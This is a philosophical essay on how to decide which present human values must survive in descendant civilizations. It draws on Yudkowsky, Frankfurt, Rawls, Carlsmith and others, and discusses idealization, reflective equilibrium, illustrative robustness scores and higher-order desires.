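# Criteria for telling core human values from peripheral ones when judging descendant civilizations

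## What a core value is and why a criterion is needed

Human values have changed through history and will probably keep changing. A descendant civilization is a future society that descends from ours biologically, culturally or technologically, whatever its members are made of. Its members may care about things we don't and ignore things we treasure. Some of these changes would be harmless or even welcome, but others would be a loss. To tell which, we need a criterion, which is a rule for separating the current values that must survive for the future to be good from those that can be lost. Philosophers, anthropologists and psychologists have produced ideas that could serve as such a rule, mostly while working on other questions.

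Suppose that three thousand years from now our descendants live in large habitats orbiting the Sun. They are healthy, rarely suffer, deal honestly with one another and love mathematics. But they eat a tasteless paste and do not miss flavour, and they no longer hold weddings or funerals. Trained staff raise the children in rotation, and no adult has a lasting attachment to any particular child, partner or friend. A third of the population has replaced the biological brain with a faster device that may or may not support any experience, and nobody has investigated whether it does, because the work gets done either way.

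Most readers will mind some of these losses more than others. The paste seems minor. The missing attachments will trouble more people, and if the devices turn out to be empty, a third of this civilization has nobody in it. But people react differently to such cases, and reporting a reaction doesn't give a reason why one loss should count for more than another.

### The basic terms

Value drift is change over time in what people or societies value, whether or not better information or argument caused it. A man who loved brass bands at twenty and cannot see the point of them at fifty has drifted, and so has a country whose citizens stop caring about family honour. Drift can be for better or worse.

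People value money for what it buys, which makes it an instrumental value. A grandmother spending an afternoon with her grandson usually values the time for its own sake, which makes it a final value. The distinction matters here because an instrumental value can disappear without harm, as money would if the people in the habitats still got everything it used to bring.

Some drift also changes values less than it seems to. In *Axiological Futurism* (2021), which proposes a systematic study of future values, Danaher points out that people can stay committed to an abstract value while their concrete version of it changes. A society may care about justice throughout and only recently conclude that justice calls for progressive taxation. So whether we count a value as lost depends partly on how abstractly we state it. The habitats have certainly lost weddings, but they may still mark important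 moments publicly in other ways.

What people want now can differ from what they would want if they were better placed to judge. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), an essay on what goals to give a very powerful AI, illustrates this with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but disappoint him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Working out what he would have asked for is an example of idealizing his values. In general, idealization turns people's present values into the values they would have under better conditions, such as fuller information or longer reflection.

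Fred's case is easy because he would agree as soon as he looked in the box. Yudkowsky classifies harder cases by distance. At medium distance, Fred would accept the result only after extended education and argument, and at long distance he would find his own idealized wish incomprehensible. Philosophers disagree about how far to trust this procedure, but some version of it seems hard to avoid because almost nobody thinks we should judge the far future by our factual mistakes.

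An endorsable future is one that present people would judge good by their idealized values. A core value is a present value whose loss would make a drifted future unendorsable or much worse. A peripheral value is one that can disappear or be replaced without that result. Someone who doesn't mind if our descendants eat flavourless paste, but could not call their future good without lasting attachments, treats flavour as peripheral and attachment as core. Peripheral values can still have worth, so one can be sorry that nobody enjoys a meal any more and still think that the future went well.

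### Keeping everything, or nothing

If people in 1700 had been able to lock in all their values, they would have locked in slavery. This is the problem with the most cautious rule, which would require every present value to survive. As Danaher recounts, most societies long regarded slaves and women as morally inferior to adult men with property. A few people may always have objected, but most accepted this view and lived by it until attitudes shifted in the 19th and 20th centuries. Attitudes to torture and wanton cruelty to animals have changed in much the same way. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, adds conquest to the list, noting that parents named their children after Alexander the Great, who excelled at aggressive warfare.

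We have no particular reason to think moral change ended with us. Yudkowsky asks which of today's ordinary practices will horrify people in the future as slavery horrifies us. His candidates, not all of them serious, include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

Yudkowsky also argues, with AI designers in mind, against protecting a short list of approved principles and letting everything else go. He represents human motivation as a sum, U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + …, in which each term stands for one of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. Ten well-chosen principles might roughly match the first ten terms, but everything from U₁₁ onward would count for nothing. An AI with such a list might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. He grants that human psychology does not work like this function, but the argument does not depend on it. He later made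 the stronger claim that value is fragile, so that losing even one component could ruin the outcome. A list can also be wrong, and nobody can tell from the list alone. A criterion is meant to supply the reason for including each item.

At the opposite extreme, one could require no value to survive and let our descendants value anything. A serious reason for doing so is that anyone who accepts the moral views of her own time will think history has been moving toward the truth, and she would have thought the same had she grown up in Sparta or on a Virginia plantation. To make this worry precise, Schwitzgebel describes a culture by 26 parameters, A to Z, each set between −1 and +1, so that one society might value racial egalitarianism at +0.8 and another at −0.3. On the Random Walk Theory, these settings shift at random, and people at any date look back and mistake the changes that led to their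 own values for progress. On the Arc of History Theory, the settings tend toward the best ones, slowly and with relapses.

In principle, historical data could separate the theories. If the arc is real, cultures close to a good setting should stay near it and distant ones should move toward it. If values follow a random walk, no setting should be hard to leave, and cultures should share no lasting direction. But Schwitzgebel only outlines the test, and it would be difficult to do well. A reader pointed out that a random walk with momentum would look like an arc for a long time, so Schwitzgebel thinks comparisons between cultures would be more informative than trends within one. He also accepts that a real trend might have no moral cause, since the values that spread could just be the ones that suit capitalism.

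Even if the random walk view is true, it does not follow that no loss matters. A mother who learns that hormones and habit explain her love for her children has not learned that she should be indifferent to them, and people who learn that luck explains their opposition to slavery can go on opposing it. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky counts changes as progress only if a person considers them improvements for some good reason, such as better knowledge and reasoning. A rule that does not require any value to survive ignores this distinction between progress and other change. Supporters of the rule would have to approve of the habitats even if they reintroduced slavery, or if the people in them were in constant torment, as long as the people in charge were happy with it.

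### Losing what we value while thriving

Letting our descendants decide would be more attractive if we could be sure that they, rather than competition, would do the deciding. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), described how competition could eliminate the activities we value without anyone wanting that result. In one scenario, minds that run on computers hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules that do it better, until what remains is highly intelligent but no longer conscious. In the other, minds stay conscious but only work is rewarded, so those who give up humour, music, play and idle conversation displace those who do not. These pleasures may have lasted among humans partly because they advertised health and talent to mates and allies, and they would lose that advantage in an economy with easier ways of checking talent.

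A small advantage in growth is enough to make a value rare. Suppose two groups begin equal in size, one growing by 2 percent a year and the other, which spends some of its resources on music, by 1.8 percent. After a thousand years, the music lovers make up about one person in eight, and after five thousand, about one in 18,000. This happens even though their population grows the whole time and nobody persecutes them or persuades them to stop valuing music.

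The scenario is unsettling because the usual signs of success remain. The population grows, its technology improves and its organization becomes more complex, so none of these is evidence that the things we care about have survived. *Value erosion*, a short entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, covers the broader worry that competition could let forms of life with bad values, whether countries, companies or autonomous AIs, outcompete the rest and lock those values in.

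Bostrom presents his scenarios as possibilities, not forecasts. They require unrestrained competition, and his proposed remedy is global coordination strong enough to change which traits succeed. *Predicting what future people value*, an introduction to the field on the same forum, recommends his paper, though its author concedes in the discussion below it that work of this kind has neither made successful predictions nor settled the debate, which seems fair. Still, the possibility weakens the relaxed view. If values can change because some of them reproduce faster, the fact that our descendants hold a value is little evidence that they had good reason to adopt it.

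### What "core" does not mean

People's core values are not always the ones they feel most intensely. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve, whom he hates, and tells himself that he is doing it to protect others. Yet Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and if his hatred faded he would be horrified at what he had wanted. His desire to kill Steve is extremely strong, but by his own standards a future without it would be no worse. A value can also be core without being felt intensely. Most people, for example, feel nothing in particular about being able to believe what their neighbours tell them until they lose that ability.

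A value can be useful without being core. A modern economy depends on punctuality, but a civilization that had no need of it could forget it without regret. However, people often come to love what they first adopted as a means. Someone who starts saving out of prudence may end up prizing thrift itself, and then it is no longer obvious that her descendants lose nothing when they become too rich to need it.

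Distinguishing core values from morally correct ones is harder, because the distinction depends on what morality is. As defined here, a value is core because of how its loss would affect a future, judged by present people's idealized values. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. If they are right, even our idealized values could be mistaken, and a descendant civilization that dropped one of our core values might have corrected a moral error. Its future would then be better for the change, even though we couldn't endorse it. On this view, our idealized values are at most good evidence about what matters.

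If there are no objective moral facts, idealized values are the only standard left, and the remaining question is whose values to idealize and how. Karnofsky calls himself a quasi-realist. He doubts that morality is objective but still cares a great deal what a version of himself who had learned and reflected more would think of his choices. He dismisses as silly the contrasting view that morality is just the arbitrary standard of one's own time. He dismisses it quickly, and admits that he deeply disagrees with readers who really do see the growing acceptance of homosexuality as a random change and has little more to say to them.

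Even a moral realist has to ask which changes in moral attitudes to welcome and which to resist, and has to start from the values people hold now. Danaher notes that even if moral truths are eternal, people's awareness of them and attitudes toward them have changed and will change again. Competition does not favour moral beliefs because they are true.

### Four criteria, and what to ask of them

Four criteria look like serious candidates for identifying core values. Reflective centrality is how well a value survives reflection and supports its holder's other values. Higher-order caring is caring about what one cares about. For example, a father may want to go on loving his children, whereas few smokers want to go on wanting cigarettes. Cross-cultural universality is how close a value comes to being shared by all known societies. Motivational depth is how strongly and persistently a value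 moves people to act and how well it resists trade-offs, so it covers more than how intensely someone feels hatred on a given afternoon.

Whichever of these one prefers, someone who applies it to the habitats should be able to tell whether flavour, weddings and lasting attachment are core, and a second person with the same facts should mostly reach the same answers. A criterion under which every value is core is no better than the rule that every value must survive.

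A criterion also has to avoid assuming its own answer. "Keep what decent people value" is circular because we would recognize decent people by whether they share our values. Appeals to idealized reflection can be circular in a less obvious way, since one can always declare that reflection has gone wrong when it reaches an unwelcome conclusion.

Finally, a good criterion leaves room for moral improvement. A rough test is to apply it to a slaveholding society of 1700, treating that society's values as the present ones. If the criterion classes mastery over other people as a core value that every later society must preserve, it is flawed. The test relies on our own judgement that abolition was an improvement, so it has some of the circularity that worried Schwitzgebel's sceptic, and it will not persuade anyone who regards abolition as one more random step.

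## Which values survive reflection and support others

Reflective centrality combines two questions about how much a value matters to someone. The first is whether she would keep the value after thinking hard about it, and the second is what else she would have to give up if she lost it. Answering either question requires an account of good reflection, and the usual one in moral philosophy is reflective equilibrium.

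### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls described the method of reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. Roughly, a person starts from her judgments about right and wrong, looks for general principles that would explain them, and revises both until they agree. Suppose she thinks it is wrong to break a promise to a friend, but also thinks she was right to miss a promised lunch to drive a neighbour to hospital. "Always keep promises" fits the first judgment but not the second. She can add an exception for emergencies, or decide that she wronged her friend after all. If she widens the exception to cover every case where breaking a promise would do slightly more good, she may find the result unacceptable and have to revise the principle again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy,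 and philosophers use it far more often than they explicitly endorse it.

Rawls admits only considered judgments into the process, meaning those people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose from the answer. A slaveholder of 1700 fails the last condition because he would lose his workforce under abolition, so his certainty that slavery is permissible would not count. Rawls also excludes judgments in which a person has little confidence, and critics think this excludes too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels some pull toward equality and liberty but has no clear idea of either. The same filter would remove the slaveholder's occasional unease about the people he owns, though that unease may be the best material he has for reflection.

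How much of a person's outlook survives also depends on how far she takes the process. In narrow reflective equilibrium, she finds principles that match the judgments she began with and changes very little. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls and the philosopher Norman Daniels both favour, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from psychology, economics and other fields. She may have to give up any of her judgments, and Rawls doubted that anyone could ever complete the process.

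Daniels adds that the background theories need some support beyond the convictions they are used to defend. A man might defend his authority over his wife with a theory about women's nature. If his only ground for the theory is his conviction that husbands should rule, the theory gives that conviction no additional support.

Philosophers disagree about how much weight a person's starting points should have. Rawls called even his firm convictions, such as his opposition to religious intolerance and racial discrimination, "provisional fixed points". Michael DePaul allows that reflection can end in something like a conversion, as when a reader of Marx or Nietzsche abandons most of what she used to believe. Catherine Elgin holds that people need a reason to drop their starting commitments. Two people could therefore begin with the same values, reflect carefully using different respectable versions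 of the same method, and end up keeping different values.

### Robustness and support

Since there is more than one respectable way to reflect, we can ask how many of them a value survives. Call the answer its robustness. Give each acceptable idealization p a weight w(p) according to how much we trust it, with the weights adding up to 1. Then

R(v) = the sum of w(p) over every procedure p that retains v.

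A value's score, R, is 1 if every procedure retains it and 0 if none does. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (2018) develops a similar idea for a single person, defining her considered opinion as the one that stays the same as she takes in new arguments. R also accounts for what would happen if she reflected differently.

The other measure is support. S(v) is the number of other values that lose their justification if their holder gives up v.

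A family might always wait to start dinner until any guests have food. They keep this custom because they value hospitality, and they value hospitality because they value friendship. If they forget the custom, they still have their reasons to value the other two, so the custom has a support of 0. If they stop valuing hospitality, the custom loses its point, so hospitality has a support of 1. If they stop valuing friendship, they lose their reason for both hospitality and the custom, so friendship has a support of 2.

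To measure robustness, suppose we accept five procedures for reflection and give each a weight of 0.2. The family could learn all the relevant facts, try out other ways of living, work toward a wide reflective equilibrium, argue with people from other cultures, or drop any desires they wish they didn't have. The table gives invented results for the family's three values and two more, obedience to God's commands and a dislike of pain.

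| Value | Facts | Trying alternatives | Equilibrium | Debate | Dropping unwanted desires | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving guests first | kept | lost | kept | lost | lost | 0.4 | 0 |
| Hospitality | kept | kept | kept | kept | lost | 0.8 | 1 |
| Friendship | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | 1.0 | 2 |
| Obeying divine commands | lost | kept | lost | lost | kept | 0.4 | 6 |
| Dislike of pain | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | 1.0 | 1 |

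The family gives up the custom once they have eaten with people who make guests welcome in other ways. Hospitality fails in only one column, because they resent the relatives it obliges them to invite and wish they felt no such obligation. The row for divine commands is based on the assumptions that fasting, tithing, daily prayer, pilgrimage, modest dress and a weekly day of rest all depend on the belief, and that new information would undermine it. A believer would expect the facts to confirm the belief and would fill in the row differently. The dislike of pain survives every test, but only the family's insistence on anaesthetic at the dentist depends on it.

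Robustness and support agree on the family's own three values. Anything that removes hospitality also removes the custom that rests on it, so the custom can't be more robust than hospitality. Support also increases from the custom down to friendship. The two measures can disagree only when we compare values that don't rest on one another. For example, obedience to divine commands scores highest in the table on support but ties for the lowest robustness, while the dislike of pain is fully robust and supports almost nothing.

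When a value's robustness under reflection and its support for other values point to different conclusions, robustness should usually take priority. Whether a value is core depends on how bad its loss would be by the standards of present people's idealized values. If hardly any acceptable idealization retains obedience to divine commands, then losing it can hardly make a future unendorsable, however many other values it once supported. It may also have supported fewer values than the count suggests. People who lose their faith seldom start stealing. They find other grounds for opposing theft, or treat their opposition as one of Rawls's provisional fixed points. A tithe may turn into ordinary charity. A fairer count would include only the values that still lack a justification after their holders have looked for a new one.

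Support has other weaknesses. If the family values hospitality both because of friendship and because they feel a duty to strangers, they would still value it after losing either one. Friendship and duty therefore each have a support of 0, even though losing both would end hospitality and the custom. The count also depends on how finely values are described, since Friday fasts and Lenten fasts could be one value or two. Justification may also run both ways. Most philosophers read reflective equilibrium as a view on which beliefs support one another, and the family's friendships may depend partly on the dinners.

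Robustness and support together still don't measure how much a value matters in itself. A fondness for the smell of rain might survive all five procedures and support no other values, which would give it nearly the same scores as the dislike of pain. But few of us would call a future bad because its people were indifferent to the smell of rain, whereas people who no longer minded pain, their own or anyone else's, might let a great deal of it happen.

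### Measured centrality

Psychologists have tried to measure something like the support one value gives to others. In the 1960s, Milton Rokeach proposed that a belief is more central the more it connects with a person's other beliefs, so changing a central belief should disturb more of the others than changing a peripheral one.

Brandt, Sibley and Osborne (2019), in *What Is Central to Political Belief System Networks?*, looked for central beliefs in politics. They used seven waves of a New Zealand survey, the largest with 18,258 respondents. They separated questions about how much people supported particular parties, or whether they saw themselves as liberal or conservative, from questions about policies such as same-sex marriage, tax rates and teaching the Māori language in primary schools. For each wave they built a network in which every question was a node, and the link between two nodes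 showed how closely the answers went together after controlling for all the other answers.

The study measured centrality in three ways. A node's strength is the total of its direct links. Its closeness is high if short paths connect it to all the other nodes. Its betweenness is the number of shortest paths between other nodes that run through it, so a node with high betweenness connects regions of the network that would otherwise be only weakly linked. Party and ideological labels scored higher than policy views on all three measures, by an average of 0.78 to 0.97 standard deviations. The labels were also much closer than policy views to how people voted, and closer to whether they went to church or made sacrifices for the environment. The pattern held in every wave, and among people with more and less education and political knowledge.

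So group labels are more central than policy views, at least on average. Some policy views were more central than the typical label, and one of the more central ones, on teaching Māori, may partly express feelings about ethnic groups. Boutyline and Vaisey (2017), in *Belief Network Analysis*, reached a similar result with American data from 2000. Their network suggested that people organize their politics around political identity, whereas other researchers had used the same data to argue that they organize it around ideas about parenting. A social issue can be central too. When Bentall and colleagues (2025) compared the networks of different ideological groups, attitudes toward gay rights were the most central node on the right and in the centre.

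Using these networks as a guide to core values would give strange results. Support for New Zealand's National Party might be a better candidate for preservation over the next three thousand years than most views on abortion or poverty, which even the party's voters would probably find absurd. This is probably because people can organize their opinions around a label that doesn't justify them. Brandt and colleagues cite earlier work in which people adopted policy positions to match their party. A woman who favours a tax because her party does would presumably want a better reason if she thought about it. Her label may also stand in for something that would survive reflection, such as loyalty or the wish to belong, but we can't tell from the survey.

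The networks also describe how people differ from one another, which may not match how any one of them thinks. Americans who support abortion rights tend to oppose the death penalty, but changing someone's mind about one might not change her view of the other. Grossmann reports in *How we connect our political beliefs* that Brandt has since found that beliefs that go together across a society do not necessarily go together in an individual's mind. To measure support in the sense used here, a researcher would have to ask people which of their other values they would still see a reason for if they gave one up.

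### Why idealize at all

Judging values by robustness assumes that idealized values deserve more authority than actual ones. The philosopher David Enoch challenged this assumption in "Why Idealize?" (2005). His targets include subjectivism about well-being, the view that things are good for a person because she wants them, or would want them under the right conditions. Sobel's "Subjectivism and Idealization" (2009) sets out Enoch's argument and replies to it.

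Enoch compares idealizing people's desires to putting a new battery in a watch. The battery helps because there is a correct time, which the watch then shows more reliably. If the correct time were simply whatever the watch showed, a new battery could not make the watch more accurate. Similarly, it makes sense to inform people before asking what they want if their answers track an independent truth about what is good for them. Subjectivists deny that there is such a truth. Enoch suspects that they idealize only because actual desires give the wrong results, as when someone wants to drink a glass of petrol that he takes for gin. So subjectivists can either keep to actual desires and accept absurd results, or idealize and give up the idea that desires make things good.

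The complaint applies to robustness too. If we accept only the procedures that lead people to condemn slavery and cruelty, then condemning them will score very well, and we will learn nothing from the score.

Sobel answers that people often want things as they falsely imagine them. A woman may be desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they would make each other miserable. In a sense she does not want that marriage, because she would stop wanting it if she knew what it would be like. An accurate forecast, including of how things would feel, lets her want things as they really are, and nobody has to know beforehand what is good for her. Sobel compares this to a careful ice-cream tasting, in which the organizers clean the taster's palate between flavours and vary the order. They can see why these steps help without knowing which flavour she likes best or thinking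 she ought to like a particular one.

This is a good answer, but it covers only some of the procedures one might want. It justifies learning the facts and trying alternatives, because both improve the forecast. It does not obviously justify making people's desires more consistent or removing the ones they wish they didn't have, since neither tells them more about what anything would be like. Sobel is also defending an account of well-being, although he thinks the point extends to reasons for action. A slaveholder knew well what it was like to be a master and wanted to remain one. Knowing just as vividly what it was like to be a slave might or might not have changed his mind.

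Accurate forecasts may also be impossible to get. Sobel himself had argued earlier that nobody could sample all her possible first kisses, because after a few she would no longer be someone who had never kissed anyone. Comparing ourselves with distant descendants could be harder still. Someone today might have to lose her lasting attachments to learn what life is like without them, and she would then no longer be the person whose judgment we wanted.

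The dispute continues. Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders have overlooked the different purposes idealization can serve in a subjectivist theory. Jurjako (2026) still defends idealized desires over actual ones in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*.

### Which idealization

Even if some idealization is justified, we still have to say which procedure to use. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), doubts that there is a privileged answer. He contrasts people with an imaginary robot that has "maximize paperclips" written in a slot in its program. Engineers could make the robot cleverer and then read the slot to check that its goal had not changed. People instead have a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions, and idealization is supposed to determine what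 values these amount to. On this view, we don't know what people's values are until the procedure is over, so we cannot reject a procedure for changing them.

No human brain could meet the requirement of full information, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This enlarged self wants to fill the world with patterns of light that bounce between tiny mirrors and compute something he can't explain. He says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz, but it is probably not conscious. Carlsmith would be inclined to create a world of happy puppies instead, which his enlarged self tells him would be a terrible mistake. The enlarged self may have discovered something precious, or he may have gone wrong. Carlsmith sees no obvious way to tell which, and is not sure that there is a fact of the matter.

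Less exotic cases raise the same difficulty. Suppose a novel that contains no falsehoods reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who reads it will say afterwards that it opened her eyes, while her friends will say that it corrupted her. The values a person ends up with could also depend on the order in which she learns things. In a later essay, *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith also questions whether different people's idealized values would agree.

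In the table of invented scores, changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two values even when people's reflections come out the same. If dropping unwanted desires has a weight of 0.6 and each of the other procedures has 0.1, hospitality falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and obedience to divine commands rises from 0.4 to 0.7.

Letting people choose their own procedures for reflection would give some of their desires special authority over the rest. A wish to be rid of one's spite, the kind of attitude Harry Frankfurt's work on endorsement made famous, is still only a desire. People can also be as torn about how to reflect as about anything else, and if their choice settled the matter, they could never be mistaken about it. Letting them choose as they would after idealization is circular, because we would first need to know which idealization to use. Requiring that a procedure lead people to approve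 of it doesn't help much either, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would be grateful for the brainwashing.

Carlsmith also thinks this way of looking at values makes people too passive. They keep trying to find out what some better version of themselves would want, when part of the task is to decide. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith responds that the friend would be free to reject that self. What a person would value under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to choose what to do about it.

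R is still useful, although these objections make it hard to treat as a precise quantity. Carlsmith grants that his possible idealized selves could disagree about a great deal and still nearly all refuse to spend their resources on eating bricks or torturing cats. Extreme scores are also the least sensitive to the weights, while middling ones like hospitality's mean little. Friendship scores 1.0 in the table under any weighting because all five procedures retain it, but it could still fail under a sixth. A good test of whether friendship is core is therefore to apply the respectable procedure most likely to reject it.

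### Keeping the practice of reflection

If we can't say which values reflection should lead to, perhaps only reflection itself has to survive. On this procedural view, our descendants may give up hospitality and even friendship, as long as they can examine their values, hear objections and change their minds for good reasons. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the method of Rawls and Daniels to language models and treats openness to revision as part of it, since new experience or information can upset any equilibrium.

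The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends a version of the view for AI systems in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. The blogger thinks humanity should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about moral questions and revise their values as a result, and is very worried about AIs that would lock in the moral beliefs of 21st-century humans. Before any handover, the blogger would want evidence that the AIs were willing to change their values, and that their desires were stable unless they had good reasons to change them.

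The argument depends on how much value a confident mistake could lose. In population ethics, totalists hold that only the total amount of welfare matters, while critical-level theorists hold that an extra happy life is good only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. The best future for a totalist could contain enormous numbers of people just below the threshold, which a critical-level theorist would consider worse than if none of them existed. The best future for a critical-level theorist might achieve only about 1 percent of the value a totalist could hope for. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people will settle such questions without help, and so would prefer decision-makers who keep thinking about them.

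The procedural view handles the slaveholding society of 1700 well, since it would preserve that society's ability to criticize slavery rather than slavery itself. But it still leaves open which idealization to use. If there are no moral facts, Bentham's Bulldog would like AIs to act as though they answered to a parliament of moral theories, with seats in proportion to the share of humans who would accept each theory after ideal reflection. Somebody would still have to define ideal reflection before allocating the seats.

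Good reflection could also lead to conclusions that present people reject. Bentham's Bulldog remarks that if humans learned they ought to create a vast population of lives barely worth living, they probably wouldn't do it, and sees this as a reason to trust reflective AIs more than people. Others will conclude that a good procedure for reflection isn't enough. Bentham's Bulldog offers several replies. One is that, on many views, what is valuable just is what we would want if we were ideally reflective, so our reluctance would be the mistake. Another is a compromise in which current human values govern the nearby region of space and reflective AIs pursue the greatest value further away. The compromise seems more persuasive because it doesn't ask anyone to accept a disputed theory of value first.

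It is also hard to say what counts as keeping the practice. The people in the orbital habitats might debate every year whether to go on raising children in rotation, and approve of it every time. If anyone who dissents loses their place, or if nobody remembers the opposing arguments, the debate is only a ceremony. Ruling this out would require honesty, tolerance of dissent and some knowledge of how other people have lived. These are substantive values, so the procedural view still needs a list of values.

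A defender can say that the list is short, and that a society with everything on it could recover anything else it had dropped by mistake. That may be true of weddings, but it is less clear for attachment, because people who have never had a lasting tie to anyone could examine the question honestly and not feel that anything was missing.

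## Which values people want to go on having

According to the second criterion, higher-order caring, a lasting attachment is a core value if the person who has it would mind losing it. Most mothers, for example, would hate to stop loving their sons.

### Desires about desires

The idea comes mainly from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he distinguished first-order desires, for things like a drink or a promotion, from second-order desires, which are about a person's own desires. Jech's *Wholehearted Love* (2009) illustrates the difference with Augustine, who wanted honours, wealth and marriage and was disgusted with himself for wanting them. Augustine also wanted to talk with his friends and hear Ambrose preach, and he did not object to having those desires.

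Frankfurt's own examples are drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug, hates the craving and wants to resist it. When he gives in, he acts against his own will, even though nobody else forced him. The willing addict has an equally strong craving but is glad of it, and would try to restore it if it began to fade. An observer who measured only the strength of the cravings could not tell the two addicts apart. Frankfurt contrasts both men with a "wanton", who acts on whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one that is. He counts small children and animals as wantons.

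A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, but does not want to take the drug. So Frankfurt gives most weight to second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move him to act.

Frankfurt was trying to explain free will. According to Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, Frankfurt's interest shifted over the next 25 years toward a kind of psychological health, in which people are not at odds with themselves. Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, point out that other philosophers have used the same theory to explain what it is to value something. A criterion for core values needs an account of valuing, and Frankfurt's later work on caring comes closest to supplying one.

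### Caring and love

A man at a table may idly want to flick away a crumb. He has no objection to the desire, but he wouldn't mind if it vanished before he moved his hand. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) concludes that the man does not care about flicking the crumb. When people care about something, they want it and also want to go on wanting it, at least until they get it. If the desire weakens, they feel they have failed to keep it up, and they try to revive it.

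Frankfurt sees love as an especially firm kind of caring. He means concern for something for its own sake, where no substitute will do, rather than romance or infatuation. Its object can be a person, a tradition or an ideal. People cannot start or stop loving just by deciding to, and they can love something without first finding it valuable. He thinks parents find their children so valuable because they love them, and that they can love a child in whom they see no special merit.

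Love limits what people can bring themselves to do, and Frankfurt calls such limits volitional necessities. Sakovich (2016), in *The Duty to Truthfulness*, quotes his example of a mother who is tempted to abandon her child and finds that she can't. Frankfurt explains that she would be betraying herself. Nothing outside her prevents it, and she may not be thinking about her duty. An unwilling addict can't stop himself either, but he is fighting his craving, whereas the mother endorses the love that constrains her. People who love wholeheartedly won't even take steps that would let their love fade, such as moving abroad and never writing. If they wanted to, their love would already be weaker than they thought.

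David Lewis put a similar idea more simply in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989). On his account, to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict who wishes he didn't want a drug therefore desires it without valuing it. Lewis then adds idealization by defining a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, which he thinks involve imagining it as fully as possible.

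Lewis and Frankfurt disagree about cases where someone lacks the first-order desire. If a man is bored by his father's company but wishes he weren't, he already values it on Lewis's account, because he desires to desire it. On Frankfurt's account he doesn't, because he can't want to go on having a desire he lacks. Frankfurt's version fits better here, since a criterion for judging what our descendants have lost should start from values people now have. But people may also hope for values they have not yet acquired, and Lewis's version accounts for these.

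### The painless-loss question

We can turn this into a criterion by asking people who hold a value whether they object now to losing it tonight, given that the loss wouldn't hurt and they would never regret it. If they object, the value is a candidate for being core, and if they don't care, it is probably peripheral.

The conditions remove objections that have nothing to do with the value itself. Many people don't want to lose a value because they expect to be miserable afterwards, and they might accept the loss if they were guaranteed to be content. The question also has to be about what they think of the change now, since even someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would approve of the change afterwards.

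Love of one's children easily passes this test. A father asked to give it up will first object that his children need him. Suppose we assure him that someone else will look after them equally well and that they won't notice any difference. Most fathers would still refuse, because the assurance covers the children's welfare but not the father's wish to go on loving them. In another passage that Sakovich quotes, Frankfurt says that his children are important to him and that loving them is also important to him.

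Someone may enjoy coffee every morning without minding whether she goes on liking it. If she lost the taste overnight, with no withdrawal headache, she would drink tea instead. In *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt similarly says that a person can want the pleasure of an ice cream cone without caring about it. A coffee merchant who has spent thirty years training his palate may mind losing his taste for coffee, so whether someone wants to keep a value depends on the person as well as on the value.

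A grudge may or may not pass this test. Suppose a woman's brother cheated her out of an inheritance, and she has been angry with him for years. She may be tired of the anger and delighted to lose it, as long as she still believes he wronged her. Or she may feel that if she stopped being angry, he would have got away with it. In that case she wants to keep the grudge, so it passes, as the willing addict's craving does.

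Religious faith is more complicated. A devout woman will probably object to losing her faith more strongly than the father did, and telling her that she would never regret the loss will make it sound worse. But believers differ on whether they would want to keep their faith if there were no God. Some would, because they love the prayers and the community. Others would say that they believe because it is true and would not want to be deceived. This second group's objection to losing their faith is only as good as their grounds for holding it, whereas the father's love does not depend on any comparable claim about the world.

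The assurance we gave the father creates a new problem. Suppose we could promise a campaigner who wants people to stop dying of malaria that the disease would disappear on the same date whether or not she cared. She might happily lose interest, and her concern for the victims would then look peripheral, which seems wrong. Without the assurance, though, almost every goal passes the test, because people who lose interest in a goal are less likely to achieve it. Even a man who wants to win next week's raffle has some reason to stay interested until he has bought a ticket.

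It therefore helps to ask the question both with the assurance, to learn whether people value the caring itself, and without it, to learn whether they value what the caring achieves. The version without the assurance is usually more realistic for a whole civilization. One campaigner against malaria can retire because others will carry on, but a civilization in which nobody cares whether people die of malaria has no one left to fulfil the assurance.

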